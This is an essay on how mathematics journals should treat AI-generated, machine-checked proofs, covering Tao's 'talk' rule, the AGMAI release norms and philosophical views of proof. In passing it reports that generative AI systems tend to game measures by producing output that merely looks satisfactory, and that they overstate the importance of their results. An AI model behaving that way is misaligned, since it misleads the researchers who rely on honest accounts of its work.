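It is easier to defend having a line than to defend where it is drawn. Chow had sat on a prize committee that honoured a proof relying on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program, even though one crucial component was available only by emailing an author. That proof was neither entirely human nor entirely a machine's. Jason Rute raised the case of an author who gets a proof from an AI system and then understands it fully. Riehl thought the answer might depend on how long the argument is and how easy it looks in retrospect. But if we trust human proofs because somebody vouches for them and can fill the gaps, an author who has mastered an AI system's argument provides the same assurance. Riehl's own defence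 seems to favour judging a proof by whether anybody understands it rather than by who found it.

Chow also raised a practical objection, predicting that most people will lie about using AI if admitting it means months of struggle with a proof assistant. Rute had already met a doctoral student who hid that a language model had supplied a key idea for a thesis, for fear of being looked down on. Formal proofs have become easier to produce since 2025, which has weakened this objection but hasn't removed it, because most of OpenAI's October papers came without Lean code.

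Even universal compliance would leave referees a lot to sort out. Eric Vergo, a former Apple engineer who describes himself as barely a mathematician, spent about 100 hours prompting Anthropic's Claude Code to write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family. The code compiled, but Vergo could not tell whether it captured his original idea, because it used objects and techniques he had never met. He had thought Lean would protect mathematics from careless AI-generated work, but he grew less confident of this. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, agreed that AI systems could already produce correct mathematics checked by Lean, though "perhaps not interesting".

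### What still has to be argued

A machine check can mislead unless a competent person has confirmed that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Once that is done and the kernel accepts the proof, correctness is settled. But correctness is then a weaker reason to publish than it was, because anyone can download the file and trust the theorem without a journal, so publication has to add something else.

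Voevodsky would have the referee judge whether the result is interesting. That is easy for the few theorems mathematicians have long agreed they wanted, but most papers aren't like that. Lehalle argues that a typical paper tries to persuade readers that some corner of mathematics is worth formalizing and looking at from a particular angle. He describes discussing with referees whether to split one of his papers in two, and whether to write another in the language of probability or of differential equations. Nobody questioned whether the proofs were correct. A referee who sees only a statement and a certificate can't have discussions like these.

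Kevin Carlson raised the same difficulty in the discussion of Riehl's proposal. For nearly every paper, a reader has to answer "why do I care?" before correctness matters, and Carlson thought language models have a deep tendency to overstate the importance of their results. The mathematician John Baez expected that if universities and editors began to prize formal proofs, people would produce many rigorous proofs of boring results, along with results that nobody understands.

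The word "interesting" is also ambiguous. A theorem can be interesting because people want to know whether it is true, or because its proof contains an idea they can use elsewhere. A referee can judge only the first from the statement. The two used to go together, and mathematicians often chose their famous problems with that in mind. Lehalle points out that they valued the Navier–Stokes problem because they expected to learn a great deal while solving it. If a machine solves it and nobody learns much, a referee who judges the paper by the problem's fame will overrate it.

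### A million lines that nobody understands

Kontorovich, who wants ten certified papers a year, saw before most people did that a certified proof can be a disappointment. His *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, based on a lecture he gave at a 2023 workshop, presents AI solving the Riemann hypothesis as a possible "Holy Grail", then describes a nightmare in which the proof is a million lines long, dense and incomprehensible. In the slides of Macbeth (2025), *Proofs and the tools they use*, mathematicians then "spend the rest of their lives trying to understand what it means". Kontorovich thought this was still some way off, and in 2025 he still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain formidable even for sophisticated AI.

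On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper. The next day the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. He explained, "I can't produce anything readable anyway."

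Voevodsky's rule is unlikely to get a better test than this proof. The proof is correct, and no referee would call the Riemann hypothesis uninteresting, so under the rule a journal should publish it. There is a real case for doing so. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast test for prime numbers never gives a wrong answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's code also proves this stronger hypothesis for the functions Miller needed, so anyone can now use the test without assuming the hypothesis or knowing why it holds. Kontorovich's standard parts would work in the same way.

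Defenders of the rule can add that understanding may come later. Kontorovich, following the mathematician William Thurston, regards a proof as the start of understanding. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years. On this view, a journal that waits for an explanation withholds a true and important theorem for no good reason.

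Some early evidence favours this reply. The day after the announcement, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 164-page guide to the argument, and a day later a 265-page version. Three AI systems helped write it. But the guide doesn't yet explain the proof in full, because it reduces the main inequality, and with it the Riemann hypothesis, to thirteen simpler hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

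Rubinstein also didn't need a journal to accept the Lean code before starting, because the code was already public and checked. That weakens the case for publishing early, since the theorem was available to anyone who wanted to use or explain it. A journal mainly adds credit, which an editor can withhold until the author explains the argument. Accepting the code on Voevodsky's terms would give up that leverage and leave the explaining to volunteers.

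## The view that a proof nobody can explain is not ready to publish

An editor who withheld credit until an author could explain the argument would be following a rule that Terence Tao proposed in August 2026, three months before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao proposed it in an essay that grew out of his public lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. He mentions tests in which AI systems solved most of a set of ten new research problems, but he declines to argue about how capable the systems are. He asks readers to suppose that they will soon handle a reasonable share of research, and then asks what mathematicians would want from them.

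### From solving a problem to teaching it

Tao starts with the crudest goal, solving as many open problems as possible. It fails because it encourages wrong solutions as well as right ones, and mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. He therefore adds the requirement that solutions be verified. Proof assistants do this well, and verification would be more or less enough for people who want referees to judge only whether a result is interesting.

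But nobody may understand a verified proof, not even the people who prompted the AI system. When Tao wrote, a website that collects Paul Erdős's open questions already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and several submitters had said they weren't qualified to do so. Tao therefore also wants the solver to explain the proof clearly.

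Even a clear proof does little until other mathematicians accept it, absorb it and use it in their own work, a process Tao calls *digestion*. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they can't digest a result for everyone else. For now, journals depend on editors and referees for this acceptance. Tao can imagine software that filters out submissions with missing attributions or incoherent explanations, but he doesn't believe it can replace human referees.

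The last stage is to work the result into the standard theory of its field. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, connect it to neighbouring results, and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. Many applications become feasible only afterwards, and AI systems learned their mathematics from the textbooks and papers this stage produced.

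A case from July 2026 shows how far apart these stages can be. Alpöge worked with Claude for a few hours and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture is roughly that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a standard test from calculus, other polynomial formulas can undo it. Alpöge's formulas pass the test but send three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo them. Anyone can confirm this with a short calculation.

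*After Leiden* (2026), an article in the Canadian Mathematical Society's newsletter, CMS Notes, says the formulas looked like a miracle until Tao reconstructed them. They come from multiplying polynomials, and a product doesn't determine its factors. For example, x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 equals both (x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6) and (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3). Someone who knows this can see why the formulas might send several points to the same place, and can look for other examples. The article stresses that a human supplied the reason. But Tao worked through the example with a language model, so the case doesn't show that people have to digest results without machines.

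### Why the goals come apart

Mathematicians have rarely needed to separate these goals. Solving a hard problem usually required inventing a technique, which others then learned, taught and put in textbooks, so the number of solved problems was a fair guide to progress on the other goals. Tao expects it to become a worse guide because of Goodhart's law, which he gives in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A school pressed to improve its exam results, for example, can drill its pupils on past papers, which makes the results a worse guide to what the pupils know.

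Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative systems are designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, which makes them unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to quote, such as solving a famous problem.

The worry that a proof only looks correct mostly goes away when Lean checks it. But Lean's kernel accepts correct proofs however long and ugly they are, so a search for any proof that passes can easily produce one nobody can read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example.

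The commercial incentive provoked a public protest. On 11 September 2026, days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, arguing that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark.

Four days later, Tao's blog published *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post by Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT. Cohn (2026) argues that even people who only want answers need understanding. People who bring a question to a mathematician seldom ask the one that would help them most, and working out the better question takes understanding on both sides. Cohn's claim conflicts with Kontorovich's hope for theorems that work like standard parts, and it is too strong as a generalization, as Miller's test for primes shows.

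Cohn is more convincing about the problems mathematicians set one another. He describes lists of open problems as invitations to explore a promising area. He tried for years to solve one such problem before Maryna Viazovska solved it, and her solution opened up several lines of work that he could join. A solution that nobody can follow gives other mathematicians far less to build on.

Tao has gone further. In a remark quoted in Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), he warns that solving a problem prematurely by AI alone can leave mathematics worse off, because the human effort to solve it would have developed the field. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász of Oxford argues for preserving people's ability to understand mathematics, but against keeping problems unsolved "merely to protect a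 familiar way of working". A journal can agree with Juhász and still follow Tao's rule, because the rule applies only once somebody has a solution.

### Proof abundance

Mathematical institutions developed when proofs were scarce, and journals, prizes and hiring committees all reward people for finding them. Tao predicts a move to *proof abundance*, in which AI systems produce proofs faster than people can deal with them. He expects a backlog at every stage. Some proofs will wait for verification, verified proofs for a readable write-up, and readable ones for a referee. Even published proofs will be too numerous for anyone to work into the standard theory. A faster proof checker would therefore mostly shift the backlog to later stages.

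Tao acknowledges that the literature was growing, proofs were getting longer and referees were overworked well before modern AI. But the pressure has increased quickly. In June 2026, four months before OpenAI released its 722 papers, Scientific American reported that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

Tao proposes giving less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganizing. Cohn says mathematicians now earn less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they understand it better than the discoverer did. Tao also cites the mathematician David Bessis, who recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* a theorem of his own whose proof and exact statement both came easily. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. A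 system that gives credit only for proofs would leave most of that work unrecognized.

Parts of this view have reached people who can influence hiring. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October 2026 and concluded that academic incentives must change as the relative merits of different kinds of work shift. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice", a much smaller role than replacing the referee's check.

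### Prose that is too smooth

Tao finds that current AI systems write with almost flawless spelling and grammar but poor judgment. They often explain trivial steps at length, rush through or even obscure the new ones, and fail to relate the result to earlier work. Cohn calls much of this writing "math slop", full of elaborate calculations and needless complications, though it may contain important new ideas.

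Better systems may fix these faults, but Tao also has a more unusual worry, that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and these help readers see where to slow down. If a system polishes every step equally, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and the proof becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

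Tao's main example is his own experience with the mathematician Jean Bourgain, whose papers were notoriously hard to read. As a young man, Tao covered one of Bourgain's 1991 papers with frustrated notes. By working through such papers he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out. This is one exceptional reader's memory, and many others may have given up. Still, the point matters for refereeing, because referees save time by finding the real difficulty and concentrating on it.

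Cohn says that human proofs often go through a messy stage too, but that mathematicians try hard not to leave them that way. A good author clears away the mess and still tells the reader which step is hard. An AI system could probably do the same if asked, although Tao notes that the way these systems find proofs is opaque, and companies keep the workings of their models secret.

### A talk as the test

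Tao's rule of thumb is that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a "clear, expert-level talk" on it, one that is also correct and credits the right people. The rule applies even to proofs checked in Lean.

The rule is the same no matter who found the proof. Someone who gets an argument from an AI system and then masters it can publish, as long as they give proper credit. Tao used AI to search the literature and turn his slides into the essay, and he disclosed this. The rule adds to journals' AI policies by requiring authors to show they understand the work.

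Requiring authors to lecture on their proofs would also shift more of the work from referees to authors. An AI system can write a hundred papers in a day, but nobody can learn a hundred proofs that quickly and well enough to lecture on them, so referees would receive fewer submissions. If the audience could ask questions, the lecture would also expose an author who had been passing the referee's questions to a chatbot.

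Tao doesn't specify who would judge the talk, or how. Journals don't normally hear their authors speak, and many could not easily arrange it. But a referee could ask for a video or half an hour online with the author, and Tao's list of new projects includes *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal of recorded research talks.

By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not ready for a journal when Alpöge released it.

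### A similar norm for AI companies

In September 2026 a group of mathematicians gave the AI companies similar advice. OpenAI had approached several of them about setting up an external advisory board, and with the company's agreement they instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. AGMAI's immediate task was to advise on how to release the solutions.

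AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. It then restates the old norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

If a mathematician who takes responsibility for the paper fully understands the proof, AGMAI recommends that they post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks. If nobody understands the proof, AGMAI says the company should still release it as soon as possible, but in a repository that no AI company controls. The company should first use its models to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas and to rewrite the proof as a conventional paper. It should also formalize the proof as far as possible and publish the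 prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. If it releases many results together, it should reveal how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve.

AGMAI also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding what they release, and wants non-profit institutions experienced in distributing grants to decide who gets the money. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026), a short review in Spanish, mentions fellowships and conferences as uses for the money. It also says the group wants fair access to the technology so that science doesn't split into ranks.

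AGMAI's advice makes Tao's rule easier to accept, because if the company releases the proof immediately, people can use the theorem while a journal waits for an explanation.

The group based its advice partly on a survey that drew more than 600 replies, and it says a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. That is evidence that the norm isn't peculiar to Tao, but not strong evidence of how widely mathematicians share it. A plurality can be less than half, and the group gives no percentage with the phrase. Anyone could fill in the online form, so the replies came from people who cared enough to do so. AGMAI promised not to publish replies without approval, so outsiders can't easily check its summary. The survey also asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details. People annoyed by that announcement might answer differently about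 a lone mathematician submitting a single paper to a journal.

Martin Hairer, one of the group's nine members, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that the companies can ignore them. He joined anyway, partly because nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the Fields medallists' statement, which calls on the companies to address the problems. He thought it would have been hypocritical to refuse to talk when a company asked how to do better.

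OpenAI released its papers a week after receiving AGMAI's advice. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's central premise, and AHM's *Statements* (2026) called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". The accusation is a little unfair about the timing, since OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 of the problems before AGMAI asked companies to stop. But AGMAI had also asked companies to formalize proofs as far as possible, and fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code.

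### Human proofs that few people have read

Tao's critics can reply that journals have never met this standard themselves. The usual example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification lists them all, and its proof is spread over hundreds of journal articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Hybrid Horizons' *The Reader Number*, an essay that the university librarian Carlo Iacono wrote with AI tools, puts the proof at ten thousand pages and says that almost nobody has personally surveyed them all. Iacono is not a group theorist and cites no count, but specialists have long admitted the same thing.

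The comparison is weaker than it looks. Many mathematicians, as Iacono says, can explain how the proof is organized. More importantly, the people who wrote each article understood it and could have lectured on it. Tao's rule applies to the people who write up a result and doesn't require any single person to understand the whole classification. The classification therefore differs from a proof that no one understands any part of.

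The history of the classification also supports Tao's worry. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with more than a thousand pages of new argument. When understanding is this scattered, a gap can go unrepaired for two decades. Someone who trusts Lean can fairly answer that its kernel would have exposed the gap at once. So the example counts against relying on scattered human understanding for correctness, but it doesn't show that mathematicians can do without understanding.

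The abc conjecture is a harder case. It says that when whole numbers a and b have no common factor, their sum c is seldom much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 9 = 13, those primes are 2, 3 and 13, and their product is 78. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 500 pages that he said proved the conjecture. Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt visited him in 2018 and concluded that the argument had a gap no small change could repair. Mochizuki disagreed. In 2021 his own institute's journal published the work. He was its chief editor but took no part in handling the papers.

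A journal has published a proof that leading experts reject and that few people outside the author's circle can explain. Mochizuki has spent years explaining the work in writing and would presumably say he could give the talk. His case shows that the weak point in Tao's rule is the word "convincingly". Somebody has to decide whom the authors must convince, and the test is too easy if the audience is the author's colleagues.

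But most mathematicians regard the episode as a warning. Cohn, who hasn't studied the papers, says that even if the proof is valid, it has not had the impact one would hope for, because the community has been unable to fully understand it. He calls an impenetrable solution, however well meant, "barely progress at all". A complete Lean proof would at least have ended the dispute over whether the theorem is true, which the journal did not do, but it would not have supplied the ideas that other number theorists hoped to learn.

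### Two identical papers

Asaf Hadari and Thomas Koberda raise a more philosophical objection. In late September 2026, a journal asked one of them for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. A note at the end disclosed that the author had used AI, but it was vague enough to mean almost anything. He had no objection to AI in research and no particular doubt that the paper was correct. Yet he felt instinctively that it should meet a different standard from a paper written without AI a year earlier, though he couldn't say why.

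In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) pose a thought experiment in which two papers are identical word for word, but a person wrote one without AI and an AI system wrote the other. If one proof is valid, so is the other, since validity doesn't depend on who or what produced it. Hadari and Koberda ask why a journal should treat the papers differently.

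Hadari and Koberda argue that the difference between human-written and AI-generated papers lies outside the text. Readers used to take a paper as a sign that its author had worked hard on the problem and understood it. This was only a convention, since some people publish mechanical calculations without thinking much about what they mean, and others study an AI-generated proof until they understand it deeply. But when a machine wrote the paper, readers can no longer presume that anyone behind it understands the argument. Hadari and Koberda trace part of the unease to credit, because mathematicians gain prestige and jobs from papers, and readers can no longer tell from the papers who deserves them.

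Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, reports an emerging consensus among them that journals should judge the quality of the mathematics and not how much of it AI contributed. Baker agrees, but points out that committees for hiring, tenure and prizes have long used publications in good journals to judge people. If journals stop distinguishing human work from AI work, someone else will have to make that distinction.

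Tao's rule only partly fits this consensus. It treats the two identically worded papers alike if both authors can give the talk, but if only one can, it accepts only that author's paper. That paper is more useful because mathematicians also rely on authors to clarify steps, say whether a method extends to other cases, and correct mistakes.

The argument is weaker when a paper is clear enough for any specialist to understand without help. Then the field has what it needs from the proof, and rejecting the paper because its author can't explain it would mostly deny the author credit. AGMAI's wording handles this case better than Tao's, since it requires a mathematician who fully understands the paper and takes responsibility for it, but doesn't require this to be the person who prompted the machine. If the original author can't give the talk, a specialist who understands the proof could take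 over the paper and give it.

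## The view that a proof's worth never lay in formal correctness

Tao and AGMAI accept that a Lean check can settle whether a proof is correct, but they ask for more before a journal publishes it. Several philosophers and mathematicians make the more basic objection that formal correctness was never what made proofs worth having, even the ones people wrote by hand. If they are right, a Lean file that nobody understands lacks most of what a good proof provides, not just a write-up.

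### The Standard View and the case against it

They criticize the *Standard View*, which holds that an informal proof is good because someone could turn it into a formal one. Its defenders disagree about how close the two proofs have to be. Yacin Hamami thinks the translation should be routine. Jody Azzouni thinks an informal proof only has to convince readers that a formal one exists. Jeremy Avigad allows that the translator may need to fill gaps and correct errors.

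On any of these versions, both proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n² are good because someone could formalize them. The Standard View explains why mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing on whether a proof is correct. It also makes AI-generated Lean proofs look very attractive, because if the formal proof is the real one and the prose only points to it, an AI system that writes Lean produces exactly what mathematicians wanted.

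Weatherall and Wolfson ask instead what proofs do for mathematicians. Part of their answer is that a formally correct proof may establish something trivial, or something about objects nobody has a reason to study, or it may show that a theorem is true without showing why. Many defenders of the Standard View agree with this part.

Weatherall and Wolfson also deny that a proof is valuable because it is formalizable. They don't offer an accepted proof that resists formalization, and they doubt that anybody could. If mathematicians accepted a proof that fitted no known formal system, Weatherall and Wolfson expect that logicians would be excited and would try to invent a system for it, and that nobody would reject the proof. On their account, formal logic is a theory of how mathematicians reason, much as Newton's theory of gravity is a theory of how planets move. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly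 more than Newton's theory predicts because the theory is slightly wrong. Similarly, people can usually formalize good proofs because logicians designed formal systems to fit them. That is an achievement of logic, but it is incidental to what the proofs teach.

They also point to valuable mistakes. In 1895 Henri Poincaré launched algebraic topology with a paper full of errors. He claimed that a certain algebraic test was enough to recognise a three-dimensional sphere, but later found a different space, built from a dodecahedron, that passes the same test. That led him to a better question, the Poincaré conjecture, which topologists took a century to answer. Work that grew out of it earned four Fields Medals. Poincaré's original claim cannot be formally proved because it is false, but it did more for mathematics than most true claims.

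An editor can do little with this point, since nobody can tell in advance which mistakes will be fruitful. Weatherall and Wolfson don't ask journals to print wrong proofs, and they agree that justifying a theorem ultimately takes an argument that survives the community's scrutiny. Their disagreement with the Standard View is also narrower than it first looks, since a defender can reply that formalizability explains only why a proof justifies belief, and that proofs have other merits. Weatherall and Wolfson answer that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by looking for counterexamples, trying out techniques and connecting it to what they already know, and that a formal proof, if anyone writes one, usually comes later.

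### Proof as a message

The idea that mathematicians make proofs reliable by passing them around is much older than AI mathematics. Some computer scientists hoped to make software trustworthy by formally proving that programs worked, as they thought mathematicians proved theorems. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued in response that mathematicians come to trust a proof by sharing it with one another, not by proving it formally.

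De Millo and colleagues described a proof as a message. A mathematician who finds one looks for someone to listen to it. If colleagues find it interesting and believable, the mathematician writes it up, and if referees do too, a journal publishes it. Readers then put it in their own words, generalize it and use it in other proofs, and every use that doesn't lead to a contradiction makes people a little more confident in it. Publication is an early stage of this process. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues argued that long formal verifications could never go through the same process, because nobody can really read them. People could only believe them blindly or not at all.

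*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) fairly concludes that the 1979 argument was right that accepting a proof is a social process but wrong about where the process would lead. Mathematicians came to trust Lean much as they come to trust a theorem, by using it for years, criticising it and watching it hold up. Someone who trusts Lean for those reasons doesn't believe its results blindly, even without reading them.

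In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that mathematicians clearly label speculative work to separate it from rigorous results, and used some of William Thurston's work as a cautionary example. Thurston (1994) replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the measure of success is whether mathematicians help people understand and think about mathematics. He cared more about this goal than about how mathematicians become confident in their results. He compared counting theorems to the mistake of beginners with computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize they didn't want the list.

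Thurston's example of understanding is the derivative, the basic idea of calculus. One can think of it as the slope of a line that touches a curve, the speed of a moving object at one instant, or what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. The differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear once someone translates them into a precise formal definition, but mathematicians rely on those differences to see what to try next.

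Thurston also gave an example of correct theorems harming a field. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and quickly proved one major theorem after another. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, and blamed the forbidding style of his papers, which assumed background that few readers shared. He also realised that people wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn some of the credit. In his next field he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people. The foliations story is the closest precedent for the worry that AI systems will empty a field by solving its problems, though the solver here was a human who understood the proofs.

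Thurston's account still rests on his own memory of one field. Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, warned that Thurston, as a mathematician of extraordinary power, should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, object to settling questions about proof by quoting famous mathematicians, whose opinions vary widely and change over time. Thurston was also less opposed to proof assistants than people sometimes suppose. He thought humanly checkable proofs mattered most, but he called the formalization of mathematics by computer a very worthwhile project.

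Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, made the point by imagining Pythiagora, a desktop oracle that instantly determines whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs, and the oracle would leave them no reason to search. Lehalle believes that Pythiagora has now arrived in the form of language models combined with proof checkers.

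Unlike Pythiagora, which answers only true or false, an AI system that proves a theorem in Lean leaves a complete argument, however hard it is to read. Rubinstein could not have written the guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis if Alpöge and Claude had supplied only the word "true".

### DeMillo and Lipton in 2026

After OpenAI released its 722 papers, DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three people who wrote the 1979 article, returned to it in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They consider the episode a vindication of the article, and they object to AI-generated formal proofs on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

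DeMillo and Lipton call the problem of statement fidelity "specification." Leonhard Euler found that V − E + F = 2 for a solid with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4, because it has twice as many of each, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler hadn't thought of such solids, and mathematicians took another century to work out which ones the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton fear that an AI system will translate a conjecture into Lean with similar oversights and then give a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

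That can happen, but Euler's formula is an odd example of it. No valid Lean proof could show that the formula holds for every solid, frames included. The trouble comes when the formal definitions are narrower or odder than anyone realises. DeMillo and Lipton also go too far in predicting that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the month their paper appeared.

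The regress they describe is that every checker needs a checker. To believe a Lean proof, a reader has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They mistakenly add the language model to this list. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust what a model proposes, because the kernel will reject an incorrect proof. The rest of the list is reasonable, but it shows only that a formal proof falls short of perfect certainty. It doesn't show that human review does better, since referees need checking too.

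The regress about meaning is harder to stop. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that it can end only when a person judges, without mechanical help, that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Checking that judgment formally would require another formal statement, whose meaning someone would also have to judge.

The argument from utility matters most to journals because it applies even if the statement is right and Lean is flawless. DeMillo and Lipton ask what good it does to know that a proof exists if nobody can read it. Mathematicians value proofs because they can take a technique from one and use it somewhere else. DeMillo and Lipton consider a paper effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. They conclude that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof at all, whereas Tao would say only that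 it is unfinished.

Their remedy is close to Tao's. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable proposals for short talks at its meetings, so they challenge AI companies to pick one theorem and send someone to explain it and answer questions. Acceptance would not certify the result, and the speaker would still have to persuade the audience that it deserved their attention.

### Two proofs of Pythagoras's theorem

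DeMillo and Lipton are vague about what readers should take from a proof, but Lehalle tries to define it. He says a paper conveys the author's choice of problem and angle, which he calls its *intension*, and a chain of reasoning divided into lemmas, or intermediate results. The supporting details come third, and authors can leave those to references or to Lean.

He illustrates the choice of approach with Pythagoras's theorem, a² + b² = c², where a and b are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and c is the longest. One kind of proof rearranges areas. Four copies of the triangle, one in each corner of a square with sides of length a + b, leave a tilted square of side c in the middle. Sliding the triangles together into two rectangles in opposite corners leaves two squares instead, with areas a² and b². The triangles cover the same area both times, so c² = a² + b².

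The other proof uses similar triangles, which have the same shape but may differ in size. Draw a line from the right angle that meets the longest side squarely and cuts it into pieces of length d and e. Lehalle divides the argument into three lemmas:

1. The line meets the longest side between its two ends, so d + e = c, and the two small triangles it creates are similar to the whole one.
2. Similar triangles have sides in the same proportions, so a/c = d/a, which gives a² = cd. In the same way, b² = ce.
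3. Adding these gives a² + b² = cd + ce = c(d + e) = c².

In the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the pieces are 1.8 and 3.2 long. Then 5 × 1.8 = 9, which is 3², and 5 × 3.2 = 16, which is 4².

Lean would certify either proof of the theorem. But a reader learns to cut and rearrange from the area proof and to look for proportions from the other, so the two suggest different things to try next. The division into lemmas is informative too. On the surface of a sphere, two triangles with the same angles always have the same size, so the first lemma fails there. The third lemma is plain algebra and works anywhere. Someone who wants a version of the theorem for curved surfaces can see which step to replace. Lehalle calls a step that holds the result back a weak link, and a step that others can reuse elsewhere a strong link. If an author merged the three lemmas into one, the proof would still be correct,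 but readers could no longer see which part depends on which assumption.

This leads to the practical worry that someone who asks an AI system for any valid proof of a theorem may get one made entirely of weak links without anyone knowing. Lehalle wants editors to demand a clear account of the links, and referees to check that nobody could easily improve the weak ones.

Lehalle also claims that formal scripts convey neither the angle nor the chain of reasoning, but his own definitions make this hard to accept. He defines both in terms of the concepts that appear in a formal proof, its intermediate statements and the assumptions behind each one, and a Lean file contains all of these. The file lacks an author's judgment about which of its many intermediate statements matter, which is a serious gap in a proof of 17 million lines. But a person or another program might supply that selection and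 emphasis later, and Lehalle concedes that software may one day help people extract a chain of thought from a long script.

### A machine that might be adding differently

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, ask what entitles anyone to believe an AI-generated proof, rather than what readers learn from it. They start from the difference between being almost certain and having a proof. The Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is prime with a chance of error as small as anyone likes, perhaps smaller than the chance of a mistake in a typical published proof. Mathematicians still don't count a positive result as a proof, so reliability can't be all they want.

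Tanswell and Berg then borrow a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. An operation called *quus* gives the same answer as plus until the total passes a number larger than any that people have ever used, and a different answer after that. Every sum anyone has done so far fits quus as well as plus. A language model learns from a finite set of examples, so even correct past answers can't show that it has learned plus. It might even treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.

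People learn from finitely many examples too. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that, in long experience, such deviations have been rare and easy to correct. Language models, they say, are more like aliens, and have already failed in odd and unpredictable ways. The reply is reasonable for the models of 2025, but it depends partly on experience, and mathematicians are quickly gaining experience with models.

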